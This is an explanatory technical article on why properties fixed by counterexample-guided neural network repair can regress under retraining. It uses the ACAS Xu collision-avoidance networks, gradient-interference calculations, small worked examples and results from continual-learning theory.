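# Regression of repaired properties when neural networks are retrained on new counterexamples

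## What does it mean for a repaired property to regress?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a formal requirement it used to violate, while still performing its task well. Repair usually proceeds in rounds. A search finds an input on which the network violates the requirement, further training corrects the network on that input, and a new search follows. A regression occurs when a later round brings back a violation that an earlier round removed, or causes the network to violate a requirement it used to meet. Programmers use the word in the same sense for an old bug that comes back. It is unrelated to statistical regression.

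A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, determines the output for each input. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Every output depends on the same weights, so changing them to improve the output for one input generally alters the outputs for others.

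### Properties and counterexamples

These definitions follow *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023). A property consists of an input set $X$ and an output set $Y$. A network satisfies the property if every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$. A specification is a set of properties, and a network satisfies it if it satisfies all of them. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$, so a single one shows that the network violates the property.

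The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers computed the recommendations in advance and stored them as a table of scores. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table holds five scores for each of 120 million discrete situations and takes up over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. They trained a network of about 2.4 MB to approximate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) describe and verify a later version that splits the work among 45 small networks to make lookup faster. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

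Each of the 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees. In these networks the lowest score is the advice given. (The table in the compression paper has the opposite convention, and takes the highest score as best.)

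Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the system. The input set of Property 2 covers cases where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The angles can take any value. The output set contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the maximum. Since low scores are good, the property requires that "clear of conflict" never be rated the worst of the five options when the intruder is slow and distant. This is a weak requirement, and it doesn't specify which advisory the network should give.

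Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. It held on one and failed on 35. They later judged the failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A violation of property 2 is therefore not evidence that an aircraft is dangerous. Work on repair still uses the property as a benchmark because so many of the networks violate it. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks, which they report as all those in violation.

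### Margins, verifiers and falsifiers

Whether an output lies in $Y$ is a yes-or-no matter, and training needs something it can increase gradually. A satisfaction function supplies this. It maps each output to a number, here called the margin, that is negative exactly when the output violates the property. For property 2, with $y_1$ as the score for clear of conflict, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use

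$$m(y) = \max_{i \neq 1} y_i - y_1.$$

In an invented example, clear of conflict scores 20 and the turns score 15, 18, 11 and 12. The margin is 18 − 20 = −2, a violation. If retraining lowers the first score to 17 and leaves the others alone, the margin becomes 1 and the property holds, but the advice is still strong left, at 11. When a property requires several conditions at once, its margin is the smallest of their separate margins; when any one of them is enough, it is the largest.

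A network satisfies a property if and only if the smallest margin over the whole input set is zero or more. A verifier is a tool that can prove this, and a complete verifier also finds a counterexample whenever one exists. The 2017 paper Reluplex presents a complete verifier of the same name and shows that the problem it solves is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Property 1 caps the clear-of-conflict score at 1,500 in the same region as property 2. Checking it with Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network on average for the 41 networks where the check finished, and the check timed out on the other four.

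A falsifier is faster than a verifier but cannot prove that a property holds. It searches for inputs with a negative margin, typically by starting from random points and following the slope of the margin downhill. Any counterexample it finds is as good as a verifier's, but if it finds none, the property may still be violated. On the ACAS Xu networks, Boetius and colleagues found that a common gradient-based falsifier, run from ten random starting points, generally failed to find counterexamples to property 2 in networks that had them. A different falsifier, built for SpecRepair, did find them and ran about ten times faster than the verifier.

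### The repair loop

With these parts the loop that SpecRepair runs is short:

1. The falsifier searches the input set of each property for counterexamples.
2. If it finds any, retraining changes the weights until the margin at those inputs is no longer negative. The loss for the original task stays in the objective, so that the network does not drift far from its job.
3. The falsifier searches the changed network, and retraining resumes if something turns up.
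4. Once the falsifier comes back empty, a verifier checks the network. A proof ends the repair, and a counterexample sends the network back to retraining. The verifier may also reach its time limit with neither.

A round is one pass of finding counterexamples, changing the network and checking it again. The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs at random and used the unrepaired network's scores as the answers to preserve.

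The goal is to minimise a performance loss $J(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$, subject to a non-negative margin at every $x$ in $X$. This constraint amounts to infinitely many conditions, but each round of retraining imposes only finitely many. The designer chooses which ones to impose. The algorithm that Boetius and colleagues analyse keeps every counterexample from earlier rounds, while a simpler loop trains only on the newest.

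### Why a list of passed inputs is not a proof

Boetius and colleagues give a one-weight example in which the retrained network satisfies every counterexample on the list but never the whole property. The network computes $\theta - x$, and the property requires an output of at least 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 1, so it holds exactly when $\theta \ge 1$. Retraining selects the $\theta$ closest to zero that passes every counterexample found so far.

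The loop starts at $\theta = 0$. If the verifier stops at the first violation it finds and returns $x = 1/6$, retraining moves $\theta$ to 1/6. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and $\theta$ moves to each in turn, reaching $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{N+2}$ after round $N$. After any number of rounds, the network passes every input on the list but fails every input above $\theta$, which is always more than half of the interval. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, $x = 1$, one round would have finished the repair. The example shows that passing every listed input doesn't prove that the property holds. It isn't a prediction of how repair behaves in practice, since the same researchers saw no such endless sequences in their experiments with real networks.

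If an input $x$ passes with margin $m$, and the margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then every input closer than $m/L$ to $x$ also passes. A finite list of passed inputs proves the property only if these neighbourhoods together cover the whole input set. In the example, the newest counterexample always ends with a margin of exactly zero, so its neighbourhood has zero width.

Networks with more inputs need many more test points for the same coverage. To measure how far repaired ACAS Xu networks had drifted, Boetius and colleagues compared scores on a grid of more than 24 million points. If the grid were spaced evenly over the five inputs, each input would have about thirty values, and neighbouring values of the distance input would be about 2,000 feet apart. Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz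 and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that there were no faults between the tested points.

### Four kinds of loss

The word "regression" is often used for several different failures that can occur when a later round changes a repaired network. The network $\theta - x$ is enough to show most of the differences.

An old counterexample can fail again. After two rounds $\theta$ is 1/4, and the inputs 1/6 and 1/4 both pass. Suppose a round of training for some other requirement then lowers $\theta$ to 0.2. The input 1/4 violates the property again, with a margin of −0.05. Anyone who kept the input can detect this by running the network on it once.

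An old property can also fail at an input that nobody has seen before. Suppose the repair reaches $\theta = 1$, where a verifier proves the property, and a later round lowers $\theta$ to 0.9. The inputs 1/6 and 1/4 still pass, but 0.95, which was never on the list, now fails. This is a regression because the property had been proved. If it had only passed on a list, the failure at 0.95 might just show that the repair had never been complete. In the endless sequence above, every round produces a new counterexample, but no round contains a regression, because the old inputs stay fixed and the property never held. The number of new counterexamples is therefore not a measure of how many regressions occurred.

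A third possibility is that the property still holds but the verifier can no longer prove it. Suppose a network passes an input $x$ between 0 and 1 through two identical neurons and computes $0.5 + wx - wx$. The output is 0.5 for any weight $w$, so the property "the output is at least 0" always holds. A fast verifier that bounds each neuron separately does not account for the two terms cancelling, so its lower bound is $0.5 - w$. With $w = 0.25$, the bound is 0.25 and the proof succeeds. If training moves $w$ to 1, the output stays the same for every input, but the bound drops to −0.5 and the proof fails. Given enough time, a complete verifier could still prove the property by splitting the problem into cases.

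In practice the user sees only that the check is undecided. This happened in two of the 36 ACAS Xu repair cases that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested, where the verifier reached its default time limit without finding a proof or a counterexample. Those two networks may satisfy their properties or violate them, so it would be a mistake to count such a result as a regression, and a worse one to count it as a pass.

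Finally, accuracy on the task can fall while every property holds. If the small network is meant to output $1 - x$, then $\theta = 1$ is perfect. At $\theta = 5$ the property holds by a wide margin, but every answer is off by 4. Boetius and colleagues repaired one ACAS Xu network (previous advisory weak left, 60 seconds to loss of vertical separation) twice, once with a verifier alone and once with a falsifier run before the verifier. Both repairs ended with a proof that the network satisfies property 2, but on the large grid, one repaired network agreed with the original's predictions on 99.5% of points and the other on 14.5%.

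The scores changed by a similar amount on average in both repairs, 0.17 in the first and 0.16 in the second. Julian and colleagues observed that, in the table the networks approximate, the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. This likely explains the difference, because a small shift in the wrong direction can then change the advice in a great many situations. This is an extreme case, and the median agreement across the repaired networks was about 99.5%. But a proof of property 2 did not reveal the difference between the two repairs.

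Of these four losses, failure on an old counterexample and failure of a previously satisfied property are regressions in the sense defined at the start. A lost proof and a drop in accuracy are separate problems that need different remedies.

### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

The loss of old behaviour under new training has long been called catastrophic forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as a dramatic drop in performance on previously learned tasks when a network trains on new data. The literature goes back to 1989, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists reports of it in image classifiers, reinforcement learning and large language models.

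Research on forgetting usually measures averages. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tracks how accuracy on earlier tasks changes as a language model learns later ones, and the gap between a task's peak and final accuracy. On one model, the gap was 18.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 4.3 with the proposed method, a clear success by that standard. But a property must hold at every input in its set, so a single failing input violates it. If that input lies in a region the test data don't cover, average accuracy may not reflect the failure. Conversely, the ACAS Xu network with 14.5% agreement has lost most of the old advice but still satisfies the property.

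A different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, sometimes restores an ability that a network seemed to have lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* concludes that accuracy at a single moment cannot show whether knowledge has vanished or is only hidden. For a repaired property, whether the knowledge survives affects how easily the property can be repaired again, but not whether it holds now, which depends on the network's current weights.

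## Why does fixing a new counterexample bring back an old violation?

Retraining on a new counterexample changes the weights to raise the margin there. Because all outputs share those weights, the margin at an old counterexample changes too, and nothing in the new training step stops it from falling. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) describes this for networks that control robots and vehicles, where repairing failures one at a time can break behaviour that was already correct. Some repairs do no damage, depending on how the two margins respond to changes in the weights and how large the old counterexample's margin was before retraining.

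### What one step does to the old margin

Let $m_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ and $m_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the margins at the old and new counterexamples when the weights are $\theta$. The gradient of a margin, $\nabla m$, lists how fast the margin rises as each weight increases. The most direct way to raise the new margin is to add $\eta \nabla m_{\text{new}}$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the old margin changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that step (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

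$$m_{\text{old}}(\theta + \eta \nabla m_{\text{new}}) \approx m_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \eta \, \nabla m_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla m_{\text{new}}.$$

The same formula applied to the new margin gives a rise of $\eta \|\nabla m_{\text{new}}\|^2$, which is never negative. The inner product in the old margin's formula can have either sign, and it is zero if the two margins depend on no common weights. The old margin rises if the inner product is positive and falls if it is negative. The violation returns when the old margin was smaller than this drop of $\eta\,|\nabla m_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla m_{\text{new}}|$.

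*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to define transfer and interference, with gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the margins. Two examples show transfer if the product is positive and interference if it is negative. The product is the same in either order, so if a step for the new counterexample hurts the old one, a step for the old one also hurts the new one. In the one-weight network $\theta - x$, every margin has gradient 1, so every product is positive, which is why its endless sequence of repairs never brought back an old counterexample.

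Smaller steps do not remove the problem. A repair has to raise the new margin by some fixed amount $d$, and halving $\eta$ roughly doubles the number of steps this takes. As long as the gradients stay about the same along the way, the old margin loses a total of

$$d \, \frac{|\nabla m_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla m_{\text{new}}|}{\|\nabla m_{\text{new}}\|^2},$$

and $\eta$ has cancelled out. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, recommend a low learning rate when violations alone guide the retraining, because a high one may greatly affect behaviour that is already safe. That is sensible advice against overshooting, but a low rate cannot turn a negative product into a positive one.

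### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights. Fixing the old counterexample requires $w_1 \ge 1$, and fixing the new one requires $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge 1$. The margins are $w_1 - 1$ and $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 - 1$. Their gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, both have length 1, and their inner product is −0.6. The margins are linear in the weights, so the first-order estimate is exact. Each repair makes the smallest change that satisfies its own requirement.

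| | Weights | Old margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| After the old repair | (1, 0) | 0 | −1.6 |
| After the new repair | (0.04, 1.28) | −0.96 | 0 |

The old repair worsens the new violation from −1 to −1.6. The new repair then has to move the weights 1.6 along $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which reduces the old margin by 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 and undoes nearly all of the old repair. Repairing the old requirement again would damage the new one, even though the weights (1, 2) satisfy both.

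Now suppose the old repair goes further than it has to and stops at $(1 + s, 0)$, with a spare margin of $s$. A spare margin of 0.96 might seem enough to cover the loss, but the longer first move also deepens the new violation, to $1.6 + 0.6s$. The new repair then takes $0.6(1.6 + 0.6s) = 0.96 + 0.36s$ from the old margin and leaves

$$s - 0.96 - 0.36s = 0.64s - 0.96.$$

This is nonnegative only if $s \ge 1.5$. At $s = 1.5$, the old repair ends at (2.5, 0) and the new one at (1, 2), where both margins are zero.

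The spare margin needed grows quickly as the gradients approach opposite directions. For gradients of length 1 with inner product $-c$ instead of −0.6, the same calculation gives $s \ge c/(1-c)$, so $s$ must be at least 9 when $c = 0.9$. At $c = 1$ the requirements contradict each other, and no spare margin is enough.

Someone making the old repair cannot calculate the right $s$ in advance because they don't know what the next counterexample will be. A larger margin also reduces accuracy if it moves the network further from its original task, as $\theta = 5$ did in the one-weight example.

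### Minimal repairs end on the boundary

Many repair methods look for the smallest weight change that removes the violation, to try to preserve the network's other behaviour. Such a change always leaves at least one repaired requirement with a margin of exactly zero. If every margin were positive, moving the weights slightly back towards their original values would keep every margin positive and make the change smaller, so the repair would not have been the smallest.

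*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that scores two labels −2 and 2 on the input (3, 4). The repair must make the first score at least as high as the second. The smallest such change to the output layer, measured by the largest change in any one weight, makes both scores 0. This meets the requirement, but the scores are now tied, and the paper's definition of a classifier resolves ties arbitrarily.

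*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example of the same thing with two requirements at once. One input must produce an output between −1 and −0.8, and another must produce an output between −0.2 and 0. The unrepaired network returns −0.5 and −1. The paper's smallest repair changes these to −0.8 and −0.2, which are at the edges of the permitted ranges. Any later change that raises the first output or lowers the second, even slightly, violates a requirement again.

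Yang and colleagues train towards a target slightly past the boundary, $1 + \alpha$ times as far from the unsafe output as the nearest boundary point, where $\alpha$ is a very small positive number. This puts the output inside the permitted set at the end of the round but gives it little protection afterwards. In the two-weight example, the old repair starts at a distance of 1 from its boundary, so it would need an $\alpha$ of 1.5 to survive the new repair.

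Goldberger and colleagues also found some evidence that behaviour is harder to change when the margin, here the gap between a network's top two scores, is larger. They trained a digit-recognition network with 100 watermarks, which are odd inputs with deliberately strange labels that let an owner recognise a copied network. For each watermark, they then computed the smallest change to the output layer that removed its label. In every case, the new label was the one the original network had scored second, and they concluded that a resilient watermark needs a significant gap between its top two scores.

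### Where the estimate goes wrong

The first-order estimate assumes that the old margin changes linearly along the step. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives the same expansion for the log-probability a language model assigns to one old answer. The error from assuming linearity is the remainder, $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$, where $g$ is the gradient for the new training batch and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the old log-probability at some point along the step.

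*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) derives that if training on the old task has reached a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is zero, all forgetting comes from this remainder, the second-order and higher terms. A repaired margin usually still has a nonzero gradient, because retraining stops once the margin is no longer negative. Halving the weight change therefore roughly halves the damage, whereas at a minimum it would reduce the damage to about a quarter.

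Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, tested how much of the damage the first-order term explains. They trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of texts and then the topics of news articles, and measured how individual updates during the second task changed the loss on the first. In a sample from two of the models, 19 updates that passed their numerical checks raised the old loss by more than 0.05 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct old answer by about 5% or more. In 17 of the 19, the first-order term was positive and at least as large as everything else combined. Curvature added substantially to the damage in the other two. In a separate experiment, the first-order estimate predicted that one update would lower the loss by 0.13, but the loss rose by 0.29. These are average losses over 32 texts in language models,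 so the proportions may differ for margins in a small control network.

The same experiments show that the step may not be $\eta \nabla m_{\text{new}}$. Common optimisers such as Adam add a decaying sum of earlier gradients, called momentum, to the current one. In all 13 training runs that Ruscio and colleagues replayed update by update, the current gradients on balance helped maintain the probability of giving one of the old answers, while the accumulated gradients reduced it. Most of the harm came from new-task gradients at least five updates old. One should therefore predict an update's effect on an old fix from the inner product of $\nabla m_{\text{old}}$ with the change the optimiser actually makes.

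### Small changes to the weights can be large changes to the function

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) requires a patch to be small enough for the rest of the safety case to remain valid, and formalises repair as a change to at most $k$ weights. But limiting the number or size of weight changes does not limit how much the outputs change. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) raises this objection to a group of repair methods. Changing a single weight can affect the output everywhere, so a repair at one input can invalidate an earlier repair at another, however far apart the two are.

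The reason is easiest to see in a ReLU network. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a region, and within each region the network is a linear function. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, for inputs from 0 to 2, amounts to

$$N(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The second neuron is off below $x = 1$ and on above it. Suppose a repair needs to raise the output at $x = 1.1$ from −1 to −0.9. The second neuron's value there is 0.1, so making this repair through its outgoing weight means increasing that weight from 1 to 2. At $x = 2$, the neuron's value is 1, so the output rises from −1 to 0, ten times the change at $x = 1.1$.

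Changing an incoming weight can also move the boundary between regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur double the weight on $x$ inside the second neuron, which makes it $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, so it now switches on at $x = 0.5$. At $x = 0.8$, the output changes from −0.8 to −0.2. The first-order estimate predicts no change at this input because the neuron was off there, and changing its incoming weight has no effect until the weight passes 1.25. An inner product of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a weight change of ordinary size will leave the output unchanged.

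Even the smallest repair can reduce accuracy on other inputs. When Goldberger and colleagues removed a single watermark with the smallest possible total change to the output weights, the network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 94% on average, and to 56% in the worst case.

A repair can avoid this damage. Yang and colleagues repaired an ACAS Xu network that violated property 2. The output ranges they computed for the regions covered by properties 3 and 4, which the network already satisfied, hardly changed. ART, an earlier method that trains on looser approximations of those ranges, also removed the violation but changed the outputs throughout the same regions. This is only one network, but it shows that the side effects depend on the repair method as well as on which property needs repair.

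### Why the original training data may not protect the old fix

SpecRepair keeps the original task's loss in its objective. Keeping that loss would protect an old fix if the data included enough inputs like the old counterexample, because undoing the fix would then raise the loss.

A plausible hypothesis is that retraining often brings back old violations because counterexamples tend to lie where the training data is sparse. Training corrects errors at and around its examples, so the remaining errors should be more common elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur report a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% on ordinary images to 20% on images with added fog. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because it doesn't relate individual failures to the number of training examples nearby.

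The watermark experiments indirectly support the argument about protection. In one, Goldberger and colleagues changed the output layer to remove five watermarks, and 80 of the 100 watermarks disappeared without any significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. They weren't retraining on digits, so this doesn't directly test whether a data term would have preserved the watermarks. It does show that a change to the weights can barely affect the network's outputs on ordinary inputs and still change its outputs on most of the unusual ones.

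Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the original training data may be private, commercially sensitive or lost, and that fine-tuning on the faulty inputs alone makes forgetting much more likely. For ACAS Xu, Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 training inputs uniformly instead. Uniform samples can easily miss a small region. Property 2 restricts three of the five inputs to one end of their range, and if each restriction kept 5% of the range, only about one of the 10,000 samples would fall inside the region.

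A sample of inputs used to preserve the network's behavior could work against the repair. If the unrepaired network labels the sample, it gives inputs from the violated region outputs that break the property. Unless those inputs are filtered out, training on them pulls the network back towards the original violation.

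## Why can several properties repaired together keep breaking one another?

The two-weight example ended after each requirement had been repaired once, with the old one violated again. Suppose the requirements are two properties and the loop continues, repairing whichever one fails. The old property holds when $w_1 \ge 1$, and the new one holds when $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge 1$. Each repair makes the smallest change that satisfies the property being repaired.

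| Repair | Weights | Old margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New property, first time | (0.04, 1.28) | −0.96 | 0 |
| Old property, second time | (1, 1.28) | 0 | −0.576 |
| New property, second time | (0.6544, 1.7408) | −0.3456 | 0 |
| Old property, third time | (1, 1.7408) | 0 | −0.2074 |
| New property, third time | (0.8756, 1.9067) | −0.1244 | 0 |

Every repair breaks the other property, but by less each time. The old property's shortfalls are 0.96, 0.3456 and 0.1244, each 0.36 times the last. This factor is the square of the inner product, which is −0.6. Repairing the old property damages the new one by 0.6 times the correction, and repairing that damage in turn damages the old property by 0.6 times as much. The weights approach (1, 2), which satisfies both properties, but never reach it. The eighth shortfall is below 0.001, so the repair is nearly finished by then, although a count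 of regressions would still go up by one in every round and make it look like a failure.

A small spare margin ends the cycle. If every repair raises its property's margin to 0.1 instead of zero, the old property's margin after successive repairs of the new one is −0.956, −0.280, −0.037 and then 0.051, so both properties hold after the fourth. The old repair needed a spare margin of 1.5 to survive the new one in a single pass, but 0.1 is enough when the repairs are repeated. Repairing both properties at once avoids the cycle, because the smallest change from (0, 0) that satisfies both is the move to (1, 2).

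Repairing the properties in turn becomes very slow when their gradients are nearly opposite. With an inner product of −0.99, the first three shortfalls are 1.970, 1.931 and 1.892, and reducing the shortfall to a hundredth of 1.970 takes 230 more repairs of each property. A joint solution still exists, at about (1, 14.1), although it would be hard to guess this from the first few rounds.

### When no weights satisfy both properties

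Now take a single weight $w$ and two constraints that cannot both hold, $w \ge 1$ and $w \le -0.5$. Repairing them in turn moves $w$ from 1 to −0.5 and back forever, and the shortfall is 1.5 every time. Training on both at once stops the swing. The summed squared loss,

$$(1 - w)^2 + (w + 0.5)^2,$$

is smallest at $w = 0.25$, where both constraints fail by 0.75. Giving the first constraint twice the weight in the loss moves the compromise to $w = 0.5$, where the shortfalls are 0.5 and 1. No choice of weighting makes both zero.

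Two properties can place conflicting constraints on a network's weights either because the properties contradict each other or because the network is too small to satisfy both. Suppose the network computes $wx$ and one property requires an output of at least 1 at $x = 1$, so $w \ge 1$. If the other property requires an output of at most −0.5 at the same input, then $w \le -0.5$, and no network of any size can satisfy both. If the second property instead requires an output of at most −1 at $x = 2$, the constraint is again $w \le -0.5$, but the larger network $wx + b$ satisfies both properties with $w = -2$ and $b = 3$.

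A conflict doesn't always produce a visible oscillation. If each property's turn takes one gradient step of size 0.05 on that property's squared shortfall, instead of a full repair, $w$ ends up moving between about 0.21 and 0.29. Smaller steps bring it closer to 0.25. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) proves a similar result for linear classifiers trained on several tasks in a fixed cycle, with a set number of gradient steps for each task. When no weights classify every task correctly, the cycle converges to the minimum of the joint loss. So the size of the swing depends partly on how much training each round does, and the properties may still contradict one another after the loop has settled down.

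### Repair as repeated projection

Moving to the nearest weights that satisfy a property is a projection onto the set of all weights that satisfy it. Repairing properties in turn this way is therefore a sequence of projections, which mathematicians have studied for decades. The theory of continual learning, in which a model trains on one task after another, uses the same idea.

The simplest case is linear regression, which Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. They assume that one set of weights fits every task exactly, and that the model trains on each task to convergence without seeing the others. Each task leaves some freedom in the weights, and gradient descent then ends at the exact fit nearest to where it started. For two tasks in alternation, the distance to the smallest joint solution $w^*$ after $k$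 rounds of training satisfies

$$\|w_k - w^*\|^2 \le (\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,\|w^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest nonzero angle between the tasks. In the two-weight example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.6. The squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.36 per repair, so the distance itself shrinks by 0.36 for each pair of repairs, as in the table.

After each task has had one turn, forgetting is greatest when the angle is intermediate, and there is none when it is 0 or 90 degrees. After many turns, forgetting is greatest when the angle is small, because each projection then makes so little progress.

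Evron and colleagues prove that when a model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks, in a cycle or at random, its average error on them goes to zero. This guarantee doesn't hold when every task is new, and they construct sequences in which the model sees each task once and forgets almost everything, although one set of weights would fit all the tasks. This matters for repair because each round usually finds different counterexamples from the last. Unless the repair loop brings back earlier counterexamples, it is more like training on a sequence of new tasks than on a repeated set.

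Properties are usually inequalities, which Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) later analyzed in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. They require the score for every example to be at least 1, as in the two constraints above, and again assume that a joint solution exists. Each round trains to convergence with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. In the limit as the penalty approaches zero, the trained weights have the same direction as weights produced by a sequence of projections, but not the same length.

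For a linear model, the weights that satisfy such a task form a convex set, meaning the average of any two members is also a member. Projecting onto a convex set never moves the weights further from a point inside it. Each repair therefore leaves the weights at least as close to the joint solutions as before, even when it breaks the other property. In the example, the distance to (1, 2) falls from 2.24 to 2, 1.2, 0.72 and then 0.43.

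The guaranteed convergence is much slower than in the example. For two tasks, Evron and colleagues prove a bound on the squared distance that shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-1/(4\|w^*\|^2R^2))$ per repair, where $R$ is the length of the longest input. With $\|w^*\|^2 = 5$ and $R = 1$, this factor is 0.951, compared with the actual 0.36. For three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, the number of repairs in the guarantee grows with the square of the number of tasks. In random order it grows only in proportion to that number, which is a mild argument for varying the repair order.

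Even in a linear model, a poor training schedule can prevent convergence. Evron and colleagues consider a penalty whose strength is squared every round, falling from $\lambda$ to $\lambda^2$ and then $\lambda^4$. In the limit, this has the same effect as halving the weights before each projection. In the two-weight example, this halving leaves the old property short by about 1.14 after every repair of the new one, even though the weights (1, 2) satisfy both.

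### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, weights multiply one another or pass through ReLU neurons, so the set of weights that satisfy a property is generally no longer convex. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(w_1x) + \text{ReLU}(w_2x)$ and must output at least 1 at $x = 2$. The weights (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5) both satisfy this, but their average, (−0.25, −0.25), gives an output of zero. The nearest repair also may not be unique. Those two solutions are equally close to (−1, −1), for example, and the next property may be easy to repair from one and hard from the other.

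*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the projection theory to homogeneous networks of any depth. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^r$ for some fixed $r$. A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add) is homogeneous, with $r$ equal to the number of layers. The result requires that training starts from zero and finds the best possible weights for each task, with the same vanishing penalty as before. Under these assumptions, training on tasks in turn still produces weights that point in the same direction as the result of a sequence of projections, but the projections are now onto nonconvex sets.

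But the guarantee of reaching a joint solution is gone. Their counterexample has four weights and computes

$$(u_1^2 - v_1^2)\,x_1 + (u_2^2 - v_2^2)\,x_2.$$

Each of the two tasks has a single input whose output must be at least 1. The inputs are very close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Setting $u_1$ slightly above 3 and everything else to zero solves both tasks.

When the weights start at zero, training on the tasks in turn never finds this solution. The smallest weight change that solves the first task alone is to set $u_2$ to about 1, since using $u_1$ instead would take a weight three times as large. The second task then requires $v_2^2 - u_2^2$ to be about 1, and changing $u_2$ and $v_2$ again takes a smaller change than using $u_1$. The difference $u_2^2 - v_2^2$ swings between about 1 and −1, just as $w$ did for the incompatible pair, while $u_1$ stays at zero. After every repair, one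 task falls short by at least 1.5.

So two compatible properties can look exactly like contradictory ones. Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure also occurs for nearby inputs and in any task order, and that in similar constructions, training gets stuck when it starts at a random point within a bounded region. Training on both tasks at once would not get stuck if $u_1$ started slightly above zero, because the tasks move $u_2$ and $v_2$ in opposite directions but both increase $u_1$.

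They do prove that training converges when it starts close enough to a joint solution. This result is more encouraging for repair, because a trained network that violates one property out of five may already be near weights that satisfy all five. However, the theorem requires the output to change smoothly with the weights, which holds for activations such as squared ReLU but not for ordinary ReLU. How close training must start depends on how sharply the output can curve and on the size of the joint solution, both of which are hard to know in advance.

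The ACAS Xu networks have ReLU neurons and bias terms, so neither this convergence theorem nor even the result that training behaves like projection applies to them. Both results also concern finite lists of labelled examples, whereas a property covers infinitely many inputs. The four-weight example is still relevant to these networks because it rules out any general argument that alternating long enough will satisfy compatible properties.

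### How to tell the causes apart

Properties repaired together can keep breaking one another because of the order in which they are repaired, because they contradict each other, because the network is too small to satisfy them all, or because training cannot reach a solution that the network can represent. Recording each property's worst margin after every repair is a useful start, but it only distinguishes the easiest of these cases from the others.

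| Cause | Shortfalls when repairing in turn | Joint repair | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing compatible properties in turn | Shrink from one cycle to the next | Succeeds | A proof that the jointly repaired network satisfies every property |
| Contradictory properties | Do not go to zero | Fails | An input for which no output satisfies every property |
| Network too small | Do not go to zero | Fails | A proof that no weights of this network satisfy the specification |
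| Training cannot reach a solution | May not go to zero | May succeed or fail | Weights for the same network that satisfy every property, found by another method |

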